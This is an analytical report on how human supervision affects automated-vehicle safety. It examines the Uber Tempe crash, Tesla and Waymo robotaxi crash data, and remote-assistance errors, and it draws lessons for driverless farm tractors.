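|---|---|---|
| 6 | Travelling at 44 mph | Looks down towards her phone |
| 5.6 | Radar detects the pedestrian, software classes her as a vehicle | Looking down |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | Classification switches between "vehicle" and "other" | Looking down |
| 2.6 | Software classes her as a bicycle | Looking down |
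| 1.5 | Software classes her as "other" and plans to steer around her | Looking down |
| 1.2 | Software predicts a collision and holds back the brakes | Looking down |
| 1 | Still holding back the brakes | Looks up |
| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and plans a gentle slowdown | Watching the road |
| 0.02 | Travelling at 39 mph | Starts to steer left |

The driver braked 0.7 seconds after the impact.

The radar detected the pedestrian in good time, but the software never correctly predicted her path. Whenever it changed her classification, it discarded the record of her earlier positions. It therefore treated a woman walking steadily across the road as a series of new objects that were standing still or moving along the next lane. Uber had also not designed the software to expect people to cross outside a crosswalk.

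By the time the software predicted a collision, avoiding it would have taken harder braking than Uber allowed. In such cases the car did not brake or alert the driver for one second. Uber wanted to avoid hard braking for false alarms and relied on the driver to handle real emergencies. If the permitted braking still couldn't prevent the collision after that second, the car sounded an alert and slowed gently. It would not brake hard just to reduce the impact.

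The driver was streaming a television show on her phone. She looked down towards the phone for 34% of the time the car was moving. On the previous lap of the test route, she had looked down for 26.5 seconds without a break on the same stretch of road.

### Protection that Uber had removed

The Volvo had its own emergency braking, but Uber switched it off whenever Uber's software was driving, because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and the brakes couldn't choose between conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated the crash with 20 variations in how the pedestrian walked. Its emergency braking avoided her in 17 and reduced the impact speed to less than 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed ideal sensors, so 17 out of 20 is probably optimistic. But in a track test with a dummy pushing a bicycle, the standard Volvo either avoided the dummy or slowed down a lot before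 hitting it.

Uber had also reduced the crew. Until autumn 2017, each car carried a driver and a second person who recorded unusual events on a laptop. Uber then gave the driver a tablet for this task and dropped the second person, which let it run more cars. Fortune (2019) reported that other companies, such as General Motors' Cruise, used two people. The NTSB concluded that a second person could have spotted the hazard or reminded the driver to watch the road. A colleague in the next seat would probably also have deterred the driver from streaming a television show throughout the 39-minute test drive.

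These decisions violate the simple sum's assumption that m, the machine's rate of dangerous errors, is the same whether or not anyone is watching. Uber limited the car's automatic braking partly because it could rely on a driver. The supervisor's presence therefore made the machine more dangerous, and in this case the supervisor caught none of its errors. A tractor maker would repeat the mistake if it relied on the farmer to watch live video and made the obstacle sensors less sensitive to avoid needless stops.

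### Whether an attentive driver could have stopped in time

An attentive driver would probably have had time to respond to the pedestrian. The NTSB estimates that such a driver would have had 2 to 4 seconds to notice her and react. The upper figure is counted from the radar's first detection, and the lower one from when the car came out of a curve, 3.9 seconds and 74 metres before the impact, because drivers in a curve don't usually look far outside their lane.

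These estimates are somewhat cautious. The car needed 2.1 seconds of maximum braking to stop from 44 mph, and the NTSB appears to have subtracted that from the time to impact. But a car that brakes steadily to a stop covers only half the distance it would have covered at full speed. At 19.7 metres per second and a deceleration of 9.0 metres per second squared:

stopping distance = 19.7² / (2 × 9.0) ≈ 21.5 metres

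At full speed, the car covers that distance in 1.1 seconds, so full braking could have begun as late as 1.1 seconds before the impact. That would have left a driver coming out of the curve about 2.8 seconds to react. Braking somewhat later might also have saved the pedestrian by giving her time to walk clear, as in most of Volvo's simulations.

The main doubt is how early a driver could have seen her. She wore a dark coat, and the car's video shows her only about 2 seconds before the impact, which would have left less than a second to react. The investigators who visited at night found that visibility was much better than the video suggests. In a police test, an officer driving towards a colleague in similar clothes saw the colleague from 194 metres away, but the officer was driving at 5 mph and knew somebody would be there.

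The NTSB found that the probable cause was the driver's failure to monitor the road and the automation because she was distracted by her phone. It found that Uber contributed through poor risk assessment, ineffective oversight of its drivers and a lack of measures against complacency. The other contributing factors it listed were the pedestrian's decision to cross there and Arizona's weak oversight of testing.

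Uber's oversight is a better guide to the next driver's behavior than this driver's character is. She had completed the training, driven the loop 73 times in autonomous mode and received an award for her performance. From April 2017 to February 2018, Uber caught 18 drivers breaking its phone policy. Managers seldom checked the videos unless somebody had reported a problem, so the true number was probably much higher.

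After the crash, Uber went back to two people per car and limited each to four hours in the driver's seat per shift, with a break after two hours. It also installed a camera that sounds a chime when the driver looks away from the road for several seconds. The camera should catch phone use better than daydreaming, since a driver can face the road while thinking about something else. A farmer who supervises a tractor through a phone app has the added difficulty of distractions on the same screen.

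### Seventeen Tesla crashes with a monitor aboard

Tesla began offering robotaxi rides in Austin, Texas, in June 2025, with a safety monitor in the front seat. It reported 17 crashes from July 2025 to March 2026, all with a monitor aboard, and at first withheld the descriptions as confidential. Electrek's *Tesla finally reveals what happened in 17 'Robotaxi' crashes* reproduces the accounts Tesla later released. The table sorts the crashes by who or what caused the contact.

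| What happened | Crashes | Details |
|---|---|---|
| Another road user hit the Tesla | 8 | The Tesla was stopped in six cases and moving at 2 and 6 mph in the others |
| The Tesla hit something while driving itself | 6 | A chain, a trailer hitch, a pole, a parked tow truck and two kerbs |
| The Tesla hit something while a remote driver was steering | 2 | A metal fence and a construction barricade |
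| A dog ran into the Tesla | 1 | The car had braked and swerved, and the dog ran off |

A monitor can do little about a pickup truck that drives into the back of a stopped car, so nearly half of the crashes provide almost no evidence about monitoring. However, sorting the crashes this way doesn't establish who was at fault. Electrek asks whether overly cautious driving makes the cars more likely to be hit, which is plausible for a car that stops and then creeps forward. Tesla also wrote the accounts and has an interest in how they read.

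The six collisions in which the car was driving itself are the most relevant to p. In one, a tyre punctured and then touched a kerb, which a monitor might not have been able to prevent. In the other five, the monitor didn't stop the car from hitting a stationary object. Four of those five happened at 6 mph or less, which is ordinary tractor speed. So low speed doesn't guarantee that a person on board will step in, perhaps because it is hard to judge from a seat whether a mirror or rear bumper will clear an obstacle. A farmer watching a tractor's cameras would have the same trouble judging whether it will clear a gatepost.

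Only two of the 17 crashes injured anyone. In one, an SUV hit the Tesla from behind and the monitor later sought medical attention for pain. In the other, a remote driver steered the car into the fence. The car had no passengers, so the injured person was presumably the monitor. Both injuries count toward b, the injuries to the person on board, and neither would have happened in an empty car.

### Four or eight times the human rate

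Reports that Tesla's monitored robotaxis crash four or eight times as often as human drivers use the same crash record but different benchmarks for human drivers. *By Tesla’s own math, it reveals that its robotaxis are 4x worse* (Gioino, 2026) counts 14 crashes in an estimated 800,000 miles, or one every 57,000 miles. Tesla puts the human average at one minor collision every 229,000 miles, so the robotaxis crash at four times the human rate. Gioino attributes the other benchmark, one crash every 500,000 miles, to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the American road safety regulator. By that benchmark, the robotaxis crash at more than eight times the human rate.

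The human crash rate in one benchmark is more than twice the rate in the other, so the two must cover different crashes or different drivers. Gioino defines neither benchmark. The 500,000-mile figure probably covers only crashes reported to the police, the usual source of national statistics. The robotaxi count includes an incident in which a pedicab clipped the mirror of a stopped car, which few human drivers would report.

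In Jang's study of self-driving car crashes, only 26% clearly or possibly met the test for calling the police. Applying that share to Tesla as a rough correction would leave about four of its 14 crashes, or 5 per million miles. The rate for human drivers is 2 per million miles under the 500,000-mile benchmark, so the ratio falls from more than eight to 2.5. With only four crashes, the 95% range for Tesla's true rate is about 1.4 to 12.8 per million miles, which includes the human rate, so chance alone could explain the remaining gap.

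The mileage is uncertain too. The estimate of 800,000 miles extends a figure of 700,000 paid miles through November 2025, but several of the crashes happened with no passengers aboard. If the paid figure leaves out empty trips, the robotaxis drove further than estimated and their crash rate was lower. The national average also includes many motorway miles, which have fewer crashes per mile than city streets, so a city taxi would be expected to crash more often than that average. These calculations don't establish that Tesla's monitored cars crashed more often than human drivers in Austin, though they may well have.

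### After the monitors left

Tesla began removing monitors on 22 January 2026. *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026), a newsletter article critical of the company, reports 24 driverless crashes through September, the first in May. It also reports 19 crashes with monitors, two more than Electrek's list. The table omits crashes with monitors after mid-January because the mileage estimate ends then.

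| | With a monitor, to mid-January 2026 | Driverless, to September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Crashes | 14 | 24 |
| Miles | About 800,000 | Nearly 2 million |
| Crashes per million miles, calculated | 17.5 | 12 |

The driverless crash rate was 31% lower than the monitored rate. If crashes occur independently, the 95% range runs from about 65% lower to 33% higher, so the difference could be due to chance. The difference also depends on counting only paid miles for the monitored cars. If those cars drove one empty mile for every two paid ones (a hypothetical ratio), their rate would be 11.7 crashes per million miles, almost the same as the driverless rate.

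Driverless mileage rose faster than crashes in the third quarter, although Motorhead describes crashes as surging in August and September. The monthly crash count rose from three to nine before falling to six. 苏 (2026), in *特斯拉加速切割“旧故事”，马斯克回应“FSD入华*, reports that the total driverless distance grew about eightfold that quarter, to nearly 3.2 million kilometres. That implies the cars had driven roughly 250,000 miles by the end of June and drove another 1.75 million in the next three months. They had six crashes in the first period and 18 in the second, so the rate fell from about 24 to 10 per million miles. These are small numbers, but they don't suggest that the driverless cars were getting worse.

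In July, Tesla's head of AI cited more than 380,000 unsupervised miles with "zero notable incidents" (Compton, 2026, *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with 'zero notable incidents'*). The driverless cars had already had at least six crashes by then, so the claim is true only if none of those crashes counts as notable.

### Why monitored cars can crash more even if monitors help

Companies tend to remove monitors as the software improves, so the 31% difference does not prove that monitors cause crashes. This *selection problem* can make a useful monitor look harmful.

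Monitored cars can crash more often than driverless ones even when monitors prevent crashes. Suppose a company's older software makes 30 errors per million miles that would each cause a crash if nobody intervened. Monitors catch 60% of these errors but cause 1 extra crash, so the monitored cars have 30 × 0.4 + 1 = 13 crashes per million miles. The company then improves the software until it makes only 10 such errors per million miles, and removes the monitors. The driverless cars have 10 crashes per million miles, so the monitored cars' crash rate was 30% higher. But removing the monitors from the older cars would have raised their rate from 13 to 30.

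Selection also affects where cars drive with and without supervisors. *Tesla's Cybercab Has Crashed 8 Times Already, Electrek Reports* (Loynds, 2026) describes eight crashes involving Tesla's purpose-built robotaxi. Four involved driverless cars, all in Austin. The other four involved cars with human supervisors, in Austin, Lehi, Philadelphia and Tampa. Tesla has no licence to run driverless cars in Philadelphia, so a supervised crash there partly reflects the law and a less familiar city. Without the miles driven in each place, we cannot tell from the equal counts whether the supervisors helped.

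A fairer test would run the same software on the same streets and assign monitors to cars at random. A company could also compare the last weeks with monitors to the first weeks without them, provided it didn't change the software or routes in between. Serious crashes are too rare for either test to show a difference quickly, but minor contacts might be common enough. A manufacturer with a few hundred tractors could run the same kind of test in one planting season.

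### Crashes that safety drivers prevent

Crash reports leave out most of a monitor's successes, such as braking in time for a cyclist, but Uber's earlier record includes a partial success. According to the NTSB, Uber logged 37 crashes and incidents with its cars in autonomous mode between September 2016 and the Tempe crash. In one, an oncoming vehicle entered the test car's lane, and the safety driver took over, steered away and hit a parked car. This crash might count towards h in the simple sum, because the driver steered into the parked car. But the driver probably avoided a more serious head-on collision, so a count that ignores severity would miss most of the benefit.

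The same record suggests that Uber's safety drivers rarely caused crashes, since this was the only one of the 37 in which the NTSB describes a driver steering into something. In 33 of the crashes, another vehicle hit the test car, 25 times from behind. A tractor in a field is unlikely to be hit by another vehicle.

Indirect evidence also suggests that the drivers prevented pedestrian accidents. Uber's cars had driven the 11.2-mile Tempe loop about 50,000 times, or some 560,000 miles. The drivers said they routinely met people crossing away from crosswalks, which the software handled badly. Yet none of the 37 earlier incidents involved a test car hitting a pedestrian. One likely reason is that drivers braked in time. But the software could sometimes predict such a crossing when it tracked a pedestrian consistently, and many pedestrians presumably waited for the car to pass.

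Even the driver in the Tempe crash could take over when the car alerted her. About 19 minutes before the crash, the software signalled that it was disengaging, and she took control within three seconds. She may well have been an adequate backup when the car alerted her to a problem, but a very poor one when it didn't. Laboratory research on alerts suggests the same.

Companies can estimate how many crashes their safety drivers prevent by replaying each takeover in a simulator without the driver's intervention. Uber already had a way to select the relevant cases, because after each takeover a tablet showed the driver two buttons, one for a potentially hazardous situation and one for odd but harmless behaviour by the car. Simulating the hazardous cases would show how many would have ended in a collision, and dividing that number by the miles driven gives mp, the rate of crashes that supervision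 prevents. The estimate depends on how realistically the simulated pedestrians and drivers react. The simulation would be simpler for a tractor, because obstacles such as fence posts don't react, and a two-button prompt after each manual stop would take little work to add to the farmer's app.

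## Driverless taxis and the people who help them from a distance

Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, has driven many more miles with nobody at the wheel than Tesla has, and it publishes the mileage by city and year, so its record is the best available evidence on how often a machine has accidents when nobody watches it continuously. Waymo's cars can still request advice from a remote assistance agent, while Tesla's remote staff sometimes steer the car themselves.

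### Sixty-four crashes in 50 million miles

The most careful outside comparison comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group that American car insurers fund. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, used the crash reports that companies had to send to NHTSA from July 2021 to December 2024. They worked in five steps:

1. They removed duplicates, which reduced 1,692 records to 977 incidents.
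2. They discarded 239 of these, or 24.5%, because the incident happened off public roads, a person was driving, or it was not really a crash (a parking gate arm touching the car, for example). Two more had no usable description, which left 736.
3. They read each description and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported the crash to the police, ignoring the cost of the car's sensors. At least two of the three researchers had to agree, and they discussed the remaining cases. They answered yes or maybe for 159 crashes, or 22%.
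4. They kept the 64 of those crashes that involved a Waymo car with no human driver, because no other company published the mileage they needed.
5. They compared Waymo's crash rate with the rate of police-reported crashes among human drivers in the same urban areas and years, leaving out motorways, where driverless Waymo cars did not yet run.

| City | Waymo crashes | Waymo miles (millions) | Waymo crashes per million miles | Human crashes per million miles | Waymo's difference |
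|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 31 | 28.2 | 1.10 | 4.63 | 76% lower |
| San Francisco | 25 | 16.0 | 1.56 | 2.40 | 35% lower |
| Los Angeles | 6 | 5.2 | 1.16 | 4.01 | 71% lower |
| Austin | 2 | 0.6 | 3.60 | 3.48 | 3% higher |
| All four | 64 | 50.0 | 1.28 | 4.06 | 68% lower |

We can conclude almost nothing from the Austin result, because with only two crashes, the 95% range for Waymo's true rate there runs from about 0.4 to 13 per million miles. The overall result is much more certain, with a range from 60% to 75% lower than human drivers. It also doesn't depend on the mix of cities, since the gap is 67% when we weight the human rates by where Waymo drove.

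The result depends heavily on the third step, the police test. Before Teoh and colleagues applied it, Waymo's driverless cars had 372 crashes, or about 7.4 per million miles, which is 83% above the human rate. If they had kept only the 25 crashes coded "yes" and dropped the "maybe" cases, the gap in Waymo's favour would have been 88%. Their judgments look reasonable, since the reports showed police involvement in 68% of the "yes" crashes, 42% of the "maybe" crashes and 16% of the rest. The share of crashes they counted, 22%, is also close to the 26% that Jang found using a language model and a similar test on a larger set of reports.

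Waymo vehicles had injury crashes 81% less often than human drivers, based on 14 such crashes. It is unknown whether anyone was hurt in another seven. If someone was hurt in all seven, the rate would still be about 72% lower.

The study can't show how driverless cars compare with human drivers on deaths. None of the reported crashes was fatal, but at the human rate we would expect only about 1.1 fatal crashes in 50 million miles, and the chance of having none would be about one in three. The study also provides little evidence about people outside cars, who matter most for a field robot. Waymo's cars hit one pedestrian and were in three crashes with cyclists that met the police test. Those numbers are too small to rule out either a much lower rate than that of human drivers or a higher one.

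Waymo's own figures cover more miles. Sataua (2026) reports in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* that they include more than 270 million driverless miles through June 2026. Waymo found that its robotaxis had 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers, 95% fewer crashes with serious injuries or worse, and 93% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians.

The 82% and 81% figures are less independent than they look, because the IIHS miles make up almost a fifth of Waymo's total and both calculations rely on mileage and crash descriptions that Waymo supplied. Their agreement does show that the result holds when the method changes. Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, told Sataua that Waymo keeps changing its software and vehicles, so a figure based on years of driving may not describe the cars on the road today.

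### What the empty seats contribute

Of the 64 Waymo cars in the IIHS crashes, 31 had nobody inside. About 19% of the crashes with empty cars had an injury or an unknown outcome, compared with 45% of those with people in the Waymo car and 42% of human drivers' crashes. So when a Waymo car carrying passengers crashed, somebody got hurt about as often as in a crash with a human driver. On these figures, Waymo's lower injury rate comes mainly from crashing less often and driving empty, and milder crashes contribute little.

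A much larger share of the human drivers' crashes in Jang's study involved injuries, so occupied driverless cars had a clear advantage. Whether driverless crashes are milder therefore depends on which human crashes we compare them with.

Teoh and colleagues point out that having fewer people at risk can benefit the public, but that this benefit shrinks or reverses if robotaxis add traffic to the roads. Driverless tractors don't raise this concern, because farmers don't plant a field more often when the tractor has no driver.

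### A comparison with human drivers only

Both sets of figures compare driverless cars with human driving. A farmer deciding whether to watch a tractor needs to know how the same machine performs with and without supervision. The IIHS data come close to showing this, because 25 of Waymo's 89 crashes that met the police test happened with a human supervisor. But Waymo publishes only its driverless mileage, so a crash rate for supervised driving can't be calculated.

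At the driverless rate of 1.28 crashes per million miles, 25 crashes correspond to 19.5 million miles. Supervised driving therefore had a lower crash rate than driverless driving only if Waymo's cars drove more than 19.5 million supervised miles on public roads in those years. Knowing the supervised mileage would still not solve the selection problem.

The types of crash also offer evidence on whether safety drivers help. A safety driver can't do much about being hit from behind, but should be able to stop the car from running into something. If they do help, the automated car should be the striking vehicle less often when one is aboard. The table covers all companies but only crashes that met the police test.

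| Who was in charge | Crashes | Automated car was the striking vehicle | Automated car was, or may have been, the main cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody in the driver's seat | 105 | 17 (16%) | 19 (18%) |
| A driver in the car | 41 | 1 (2%) | 3 (7%) |
| A driver in the car and a remote operator | 12 | 3 (25%) | 1 (8%) |

With both kinds of supervised car combined, the automated car was the striking vehicle in 4 of 53 crashes (8%), half the share for driverless cars. We would expect this if safety drivers prevented some of the car's own errors, but with so few crashes, the difference could be due to chance. It could also reflect the different mix of companies and places the supervised cars came from. The result is therefore only weak evidence that p, the share of dangerous errors that the person catches, is well above zero for an attentive person on board.

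Teoh and colleagues want regulators to require every company to report its monthly mileage, split by place and by whether the car was driverless or supervised. Researchers could then convert the table's shares into rates. Tractor makers could easily supply similar data, since a tractor already logs its hours and can detect whether somebody is in the seat.

### Seventy agents for 3,000 cars

Waymo had about 70 remote assistance agents on duty at any time for about 3,000 robotaxis, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026). That is about 43 cars per agent, compared with the 25 trucks that one mine controller described. If all the cars are running, an agent has at most 1.4 minutes an hour for each. That is too little time to watch traffic, so remote assistance leaves p close to zero for errors that the software doesn't notice.

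The number of remote staff also limits how often the cars can get help. Assuming each request takes 30 seconds, 70 agents working without breaks could answer at most 2.8 requests per car per hour. The true rate is unknown and may be far lower. Senator Ed Markey asked seven companies how often their remote staff intervene, and School Bus Fleet's *Senate Report* says all seven refused to disclose it.

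Sharing a pool of agents avoids most of the waiting that a single supervisor causes. In the earlier queueing example, robots waited an average of 27 minutes for one person who was busy 90% of the time with three-minute requests. If 70 equally busy people share the requests, the average wait is at most 3 / (70 × 0.1) minutes, or about 26 seconds, because one of them is nearly always about to finish. A company that monitors tractors for many farms can pool its staff in this way, which a farmer working alone can't do.

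The pool of remote agents can't keep up when all the cars need help at once. During a blackout in San Francisco, hundreds of Waymo's cars stalled in intersections and blocked emergency vehicles, School Bus Fleet reports. If 700 cars requested help at the same moment and each request took three minutes, the last car would wait 27 minutes even with 70 agents. In Austin, a police officer responding to a mass shooting had to leave the scene to move a stalled Waymo. A car stopped on a road can cause harm in ways that a tractor stopped in a field usually can't.

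A collision in Santa Monica on 23 January 2026 shows the limits of a remote agent's role. A nine-year-old girl ran into the road from between stopped cars, and an empty Waymo travelling at 17 mph hit her. Waymo says the car detected her immediately and braked to under 6 mph before the impact. The girl reported minor injuries. According to the NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), an agent in Michigan called the emergency services afterwards and later directed the car to the kerb.

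At 17 mph a car covers 23 metres in three seconds, so no remote person could have helped before the impact. The agent's work afterwards was still useful, because a machine that has just hit somebody shouldn't decide by itself when to move again. In 2023 a driverless Cruise car dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had thrown into its path, and probably made her injuries worse.

### The school bus in Austin

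In Texas, drivers in both directions on an undivided road must stop for a school bus that is showing flashing red lights. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes how a remote agent released a car that had stopped correctly. It happened in Austin on 12 January 2026, at about 7:55 a.m., in clear weather:

1. A bus stopped to pick up children, with its red lights flashing and both stop arms out.
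2. An empty Waymo coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop for it. Three other cars then drove past the bus in the lane beside it.
3. The Waymo's software sent a remote agent in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?"
4. A fourth car passed the bus, on the Waymo's side of the road.
5. The agent answered "No".
6. The Waymo drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out, and the car behind it followed.

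Nobody was hurt, but if a child had been crossing, the agent's error would have counted in the simple sum under h, the accidents that the person adds. The car would presumably have stayed where it was if the agent had not replied. The technician who overrode a truck's stop at the windrow made the same kind of mistake.

But remote helpers don't explain the wider problem of robotaxis passing stopped school buses. Shepardson (2026) reports in *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents* that Texas officials had counted at least 19 illegal passes by Waymo cars between the start of the school year and the company's recall in December 2025. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) attributes the defect to the software. In certain circumstances, cars that had stopped or were stopping for a bus would move off again while the bus's lights were flashing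 or its stop arm was out. Those errors count towards m, the machine's own rate of dangerous errors.

The NTSB's account describes an agent's role only in the 12 January case. The agency is still investigating that case and similar ones, and has not determined a probable cause. Until it reports, we can't tell how many of the illegal passes began with an agent's wrong answer, or how many others a correct answer prevented. When an agent correctly answers "Yes", the car waits behind the bus and nobody has a reason to write a report.

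Waymo's software fix apparently didn't work well. Austin's school district counted five more cases of Waymo cars passing school buses in November 2025, after an earlier update. In November 2026 NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the recall had solved the problem in 2,895 vehicles. Most of the incidents happened after Waymo said it had updated every car, according to Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026).

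Five human drivers passed the same bus that morning, so people set a poor standard here. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, Koopman still estimates that Waymo's cars pass school buses illegally perhaps ten times as often as people do. Koopman, who has worked on self-driving car safety for about 30 years, calls this a back-of-the-envelope figure and doesn't show the calculation. Waymo's count in Austin may also be more complete than counts for human drivers elsewhere, because cameras on Austin's buses catch most cars that pass.

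The school district asked Waymo to stop driving near schools at pick-up and drop-off times, and Waymo refused. Koopman notes that the company could also have put safety drivers back in the cars. They would probably have been useful there. A bus with flashing lights is conspicuous and appears at predictable hours, and the error begins when the car is slow or stationary, so a safety driver would have had time to brake. The Tempe driver had none of these advantages. Supervising the cars for a few hours a day would also cost much less than supervising them constantly.

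### Why one answer should not release a machine

Waymo told Senator Ed Markey that its remote agents only give guidance, which the software can accept or reject, according to Electrek's *Tesla remote operator crashed a ‘Robotaxi’ in Houston, NHTSA data shows*. In Austin, the software accepted a wrong answer from an agent. It is often safer for the software to treat an agent's answer as one more piece of evidence.

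Suppose the software is 90% sure that it is looking at a bus with active signals, and agents answer such questions correctly 95% of the time. An agent now says "No". The chance that the signals are active after all is

(0.9 × 0.05) / (0.9 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 0.95) ≈ 32%

That chance is far too high to justify driving past a place where children may be crossing, especially when waiting takes perhaps half a minute. If a second agent independently says "No", the chance falls to about 2.4%. But two agents who look at the same dark or blurred picture may make the same mistake, so the second answer lowers the chance by less than this calculation implies.

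The result depends on how sure the software was at first. If it had estimated only a 20% chance of active signals, one "No" would have reduced that to about 1.3%. A sensible design would therefore accept a single answer when the object is probably a tumbleweed, but require further confirmation when it is probably a person. For a tractor, that confirmation could be a picture from another camera, or a rule that somebody must walk over and look.

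### Tesla's remote drivers

Tesla's letter to Markey, which *Tesla Admits Its Robotaxis Are Being Driven Remotely* quotes, says that in rare cases remote staff may "temporarily assume direct vehicle control" as a last resort. Electrek lists three crashes that happened while they were doing so:

| Date | What happened | Speed |
|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | A monitor asked for help because the car wouldn't move forward. The remote driver accelerated, turned left, mounted a kerb and hit a metal fence. | 8 mph |
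| January 2026 | A monitor asked for help with navigation. The remote driver hit a temporary construction barricade. | 9 mph |
| May 2026 | A car had stopped on a dead-end street in Houston. While the remote driver was getting it out, it went onto a grassy slope and hit a tree stump that Tesla describes as hidden. | 2 mph |

A remote drive that ends well doesn't produce a crash report, so Electrek's observation that every remote intervention in these reports ended in a collision is true but uninformative. Tesla doesn't disclose how often its staff take control or how far they drive, so nobody outside the company can calculate a crash rate. Three crashes would be alarming in 300 remote drives but might be acceptable in 30,000.

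Even if the number of remote drives were known, three crashes would give only a rough rate, because the 95% range for the expected number runs from 0.6 to 8.8. Remote drivers take over when a car is already stuck, perhaps in a dead end or beside a building site, where a person in the seat would also hit things more often than usual. A fair comparison would therefore be with people who walk to a stuck car and drive it out, but the crash reports don't include those figures.

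The three crashes show that h is not zero for remote driving, even at walking pace. In each case the car had stopped or was having trouble proceeding, and the remote driver's attempt to move it led to the damage. These collisions would not have happened if Tesla had left the cars where they were until somebody arrived, although a car blocking a street for half an hour creates other risks.

Waymo has a more limited tool for the same problem. According to its letter, a specially trained agent can make a stuck car creep forward at 2 mph, with the steering at fixed angles, to get it out of a traffic lane. The company says it has never used this function outside training, so there is no record to show whether it is safer. The low speed should help, but Tesla's Houston car was also moving at 2 mph when it hit the stump.

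### Delay, narrow views and missing context

Electrek attributes Waymo's caution to three problems with driving over a mobile connection: delay, limited awareness of the surroundings, and no physical feel for the vehicle. These problems affect a remote driver much more directly than an agent who answers questions.

A remote driver sees where the car was a moment ago, and the driver's commands take time to reach it. With a total delay of half a second (an invented figure), a car at 9 mph travels 2 metres before it can begin to respond to the driver's reaction to a new obstacle, and a planting tractor at 8 km/h travels 1.1 metres. These distances don't include the driver's own reaction time. People also tend to overcorrect when they can't immediately see the effect of their steering.

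A car that has stopped to request help loses only time while it waits, but the answer can be dangerous if it is out of date. If an agent looks at a picture of a clear road and takes ten seconds to reply, a child may have stepped out in the meantime, so the software has to check again before the car moves. Delay varied widely between the seven companies that Markey questioned, and each had set its own threshold for an unsafe delay. Those thresholds should differ, since a delay that is harmless for answering questions may be far too long for steering.

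The car in the Houston crash was moving at 2 mph, or less than half a metre in half a second, so delay was probably not the main cause. The remote driver could not see the stump, and somebody in the seat might have missed it too. A remote driver needs to see everything close to the wheels and bumpers while the vehicle is moving. An agent who answers questions needs to see only the thing in question, but has to identify it correctly. The agent's mistakes can have worse consequences, because the car then drives off at normal speed instead of creeping.

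Remote driving has further limits on a farm. A camera flattens slopes, so a bank that would alarm a driver in the cab may look level, and a remote driver can't feel the wheels start to sink. A farmer freeing a tractor from a wet hollow is usually better off walking to it.

The agent in Michigan had less context than a driver in the car would have had. After ten minutes on the road, a driver knows that the school day is starting and that traffic has just slowed for a bus. The agent received a question about one object in a city far away. The NTSB's account doesn't explain why the agent answered wrongly. Possible reasons include a poor picture, haste, or the sight of other cars driving past the bus, which could suggest that its signals were off.

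A question can also omit the hazard. "Is this a school bus with active signals?" at least mentions it, but if the question had been whether the lane ahead was clear, the agent could truthfully have said yes. Questions to farmers need the same care, because "Is the path clear?" and "Is there a person near the machine?" can have different answers.

Local knowledge may also matter. Senator Markey's office (2026) found large differences in the qualifications that companies require of remote staff. Waymo was the only company to use agents overseas, and a substantial share of its agents had no American driving licence. That could matter around school buses, which have special traffic rules. It doesn't explain the 12 January error, though, because that agent was in the United States.

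The context a remote driver lacks is often physical, such as how the ground feels and what the machine did just before it got stuck. The driver also has to work out the situation while steering, whereas an agent can take a few more seconds to look.

### Closed freeway lanes

Remote assistance can't help when the software doesn't detect a problem. On 5 November 2026, three driverless Waymo cars drove into an active construction closure on Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. The next day, another tried to get round highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. On 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways. A spokesman called them "an imminent hazard to public safety", citing the fact that they had repeatedly entered places where people were working, according to ABC News' *Waymo suspends all driverless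 taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (2026).

Waymo then stopped driverless freeway rides in every city that had them. It had done the same in May after similar incidents, and had brought the rides back gradually from late July. According to NHTSA's notice for a recall earlier in 2026, the software might let a car enter a closed construction zone and keep driving at speed. At 65 mph, a car covers 290 metres in ten seconds. If the software doesn't send a help request before the car reaches the cones, an agent who notices the error on a screen has very little time to act.

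None of these November incidents caused a collision or an injury, so they don't affect Waymo's crash rates. Nobody could have predicted them from the 68% figure in the IIHS study, which left out freeways, and Waymo's published comparison with human drivers also concerns surface streets. A good record on city streets is weak evidence of how a car will handle a road where the lanes may have moved overnight. Similarly, we can't infer much from a tractor's record in dry, open fields about how it will respond to a new irrigation trench or a temporary electric fence.

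The three cars that entered the same closure also show how errors cluster in a fleet. Cars with the same software are likely to misread a road sign in the same way, whereas human drivers make such mistakes more or less independently. The rule of three assumes that accidents are independent, so if one unfamiliar layout can cause many errors in a night, a long record without accidents is less reassuring than the rule implies. A tractor maker that updates thousands of machines at once runs the same risk, because a fault in the update could appear on many farms in the same week.

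Waymo continued testing on freeways with trained specialists behind the wheel, while its driverless cars kept giving more than half a million rides a week on city streets. In effect, the company uses supervision only where its software makes too many errors. A tractor maker that discovered a fault could likewise require somebody in the cab for the affected job until it had a fix, provided the farm still had somebody available.
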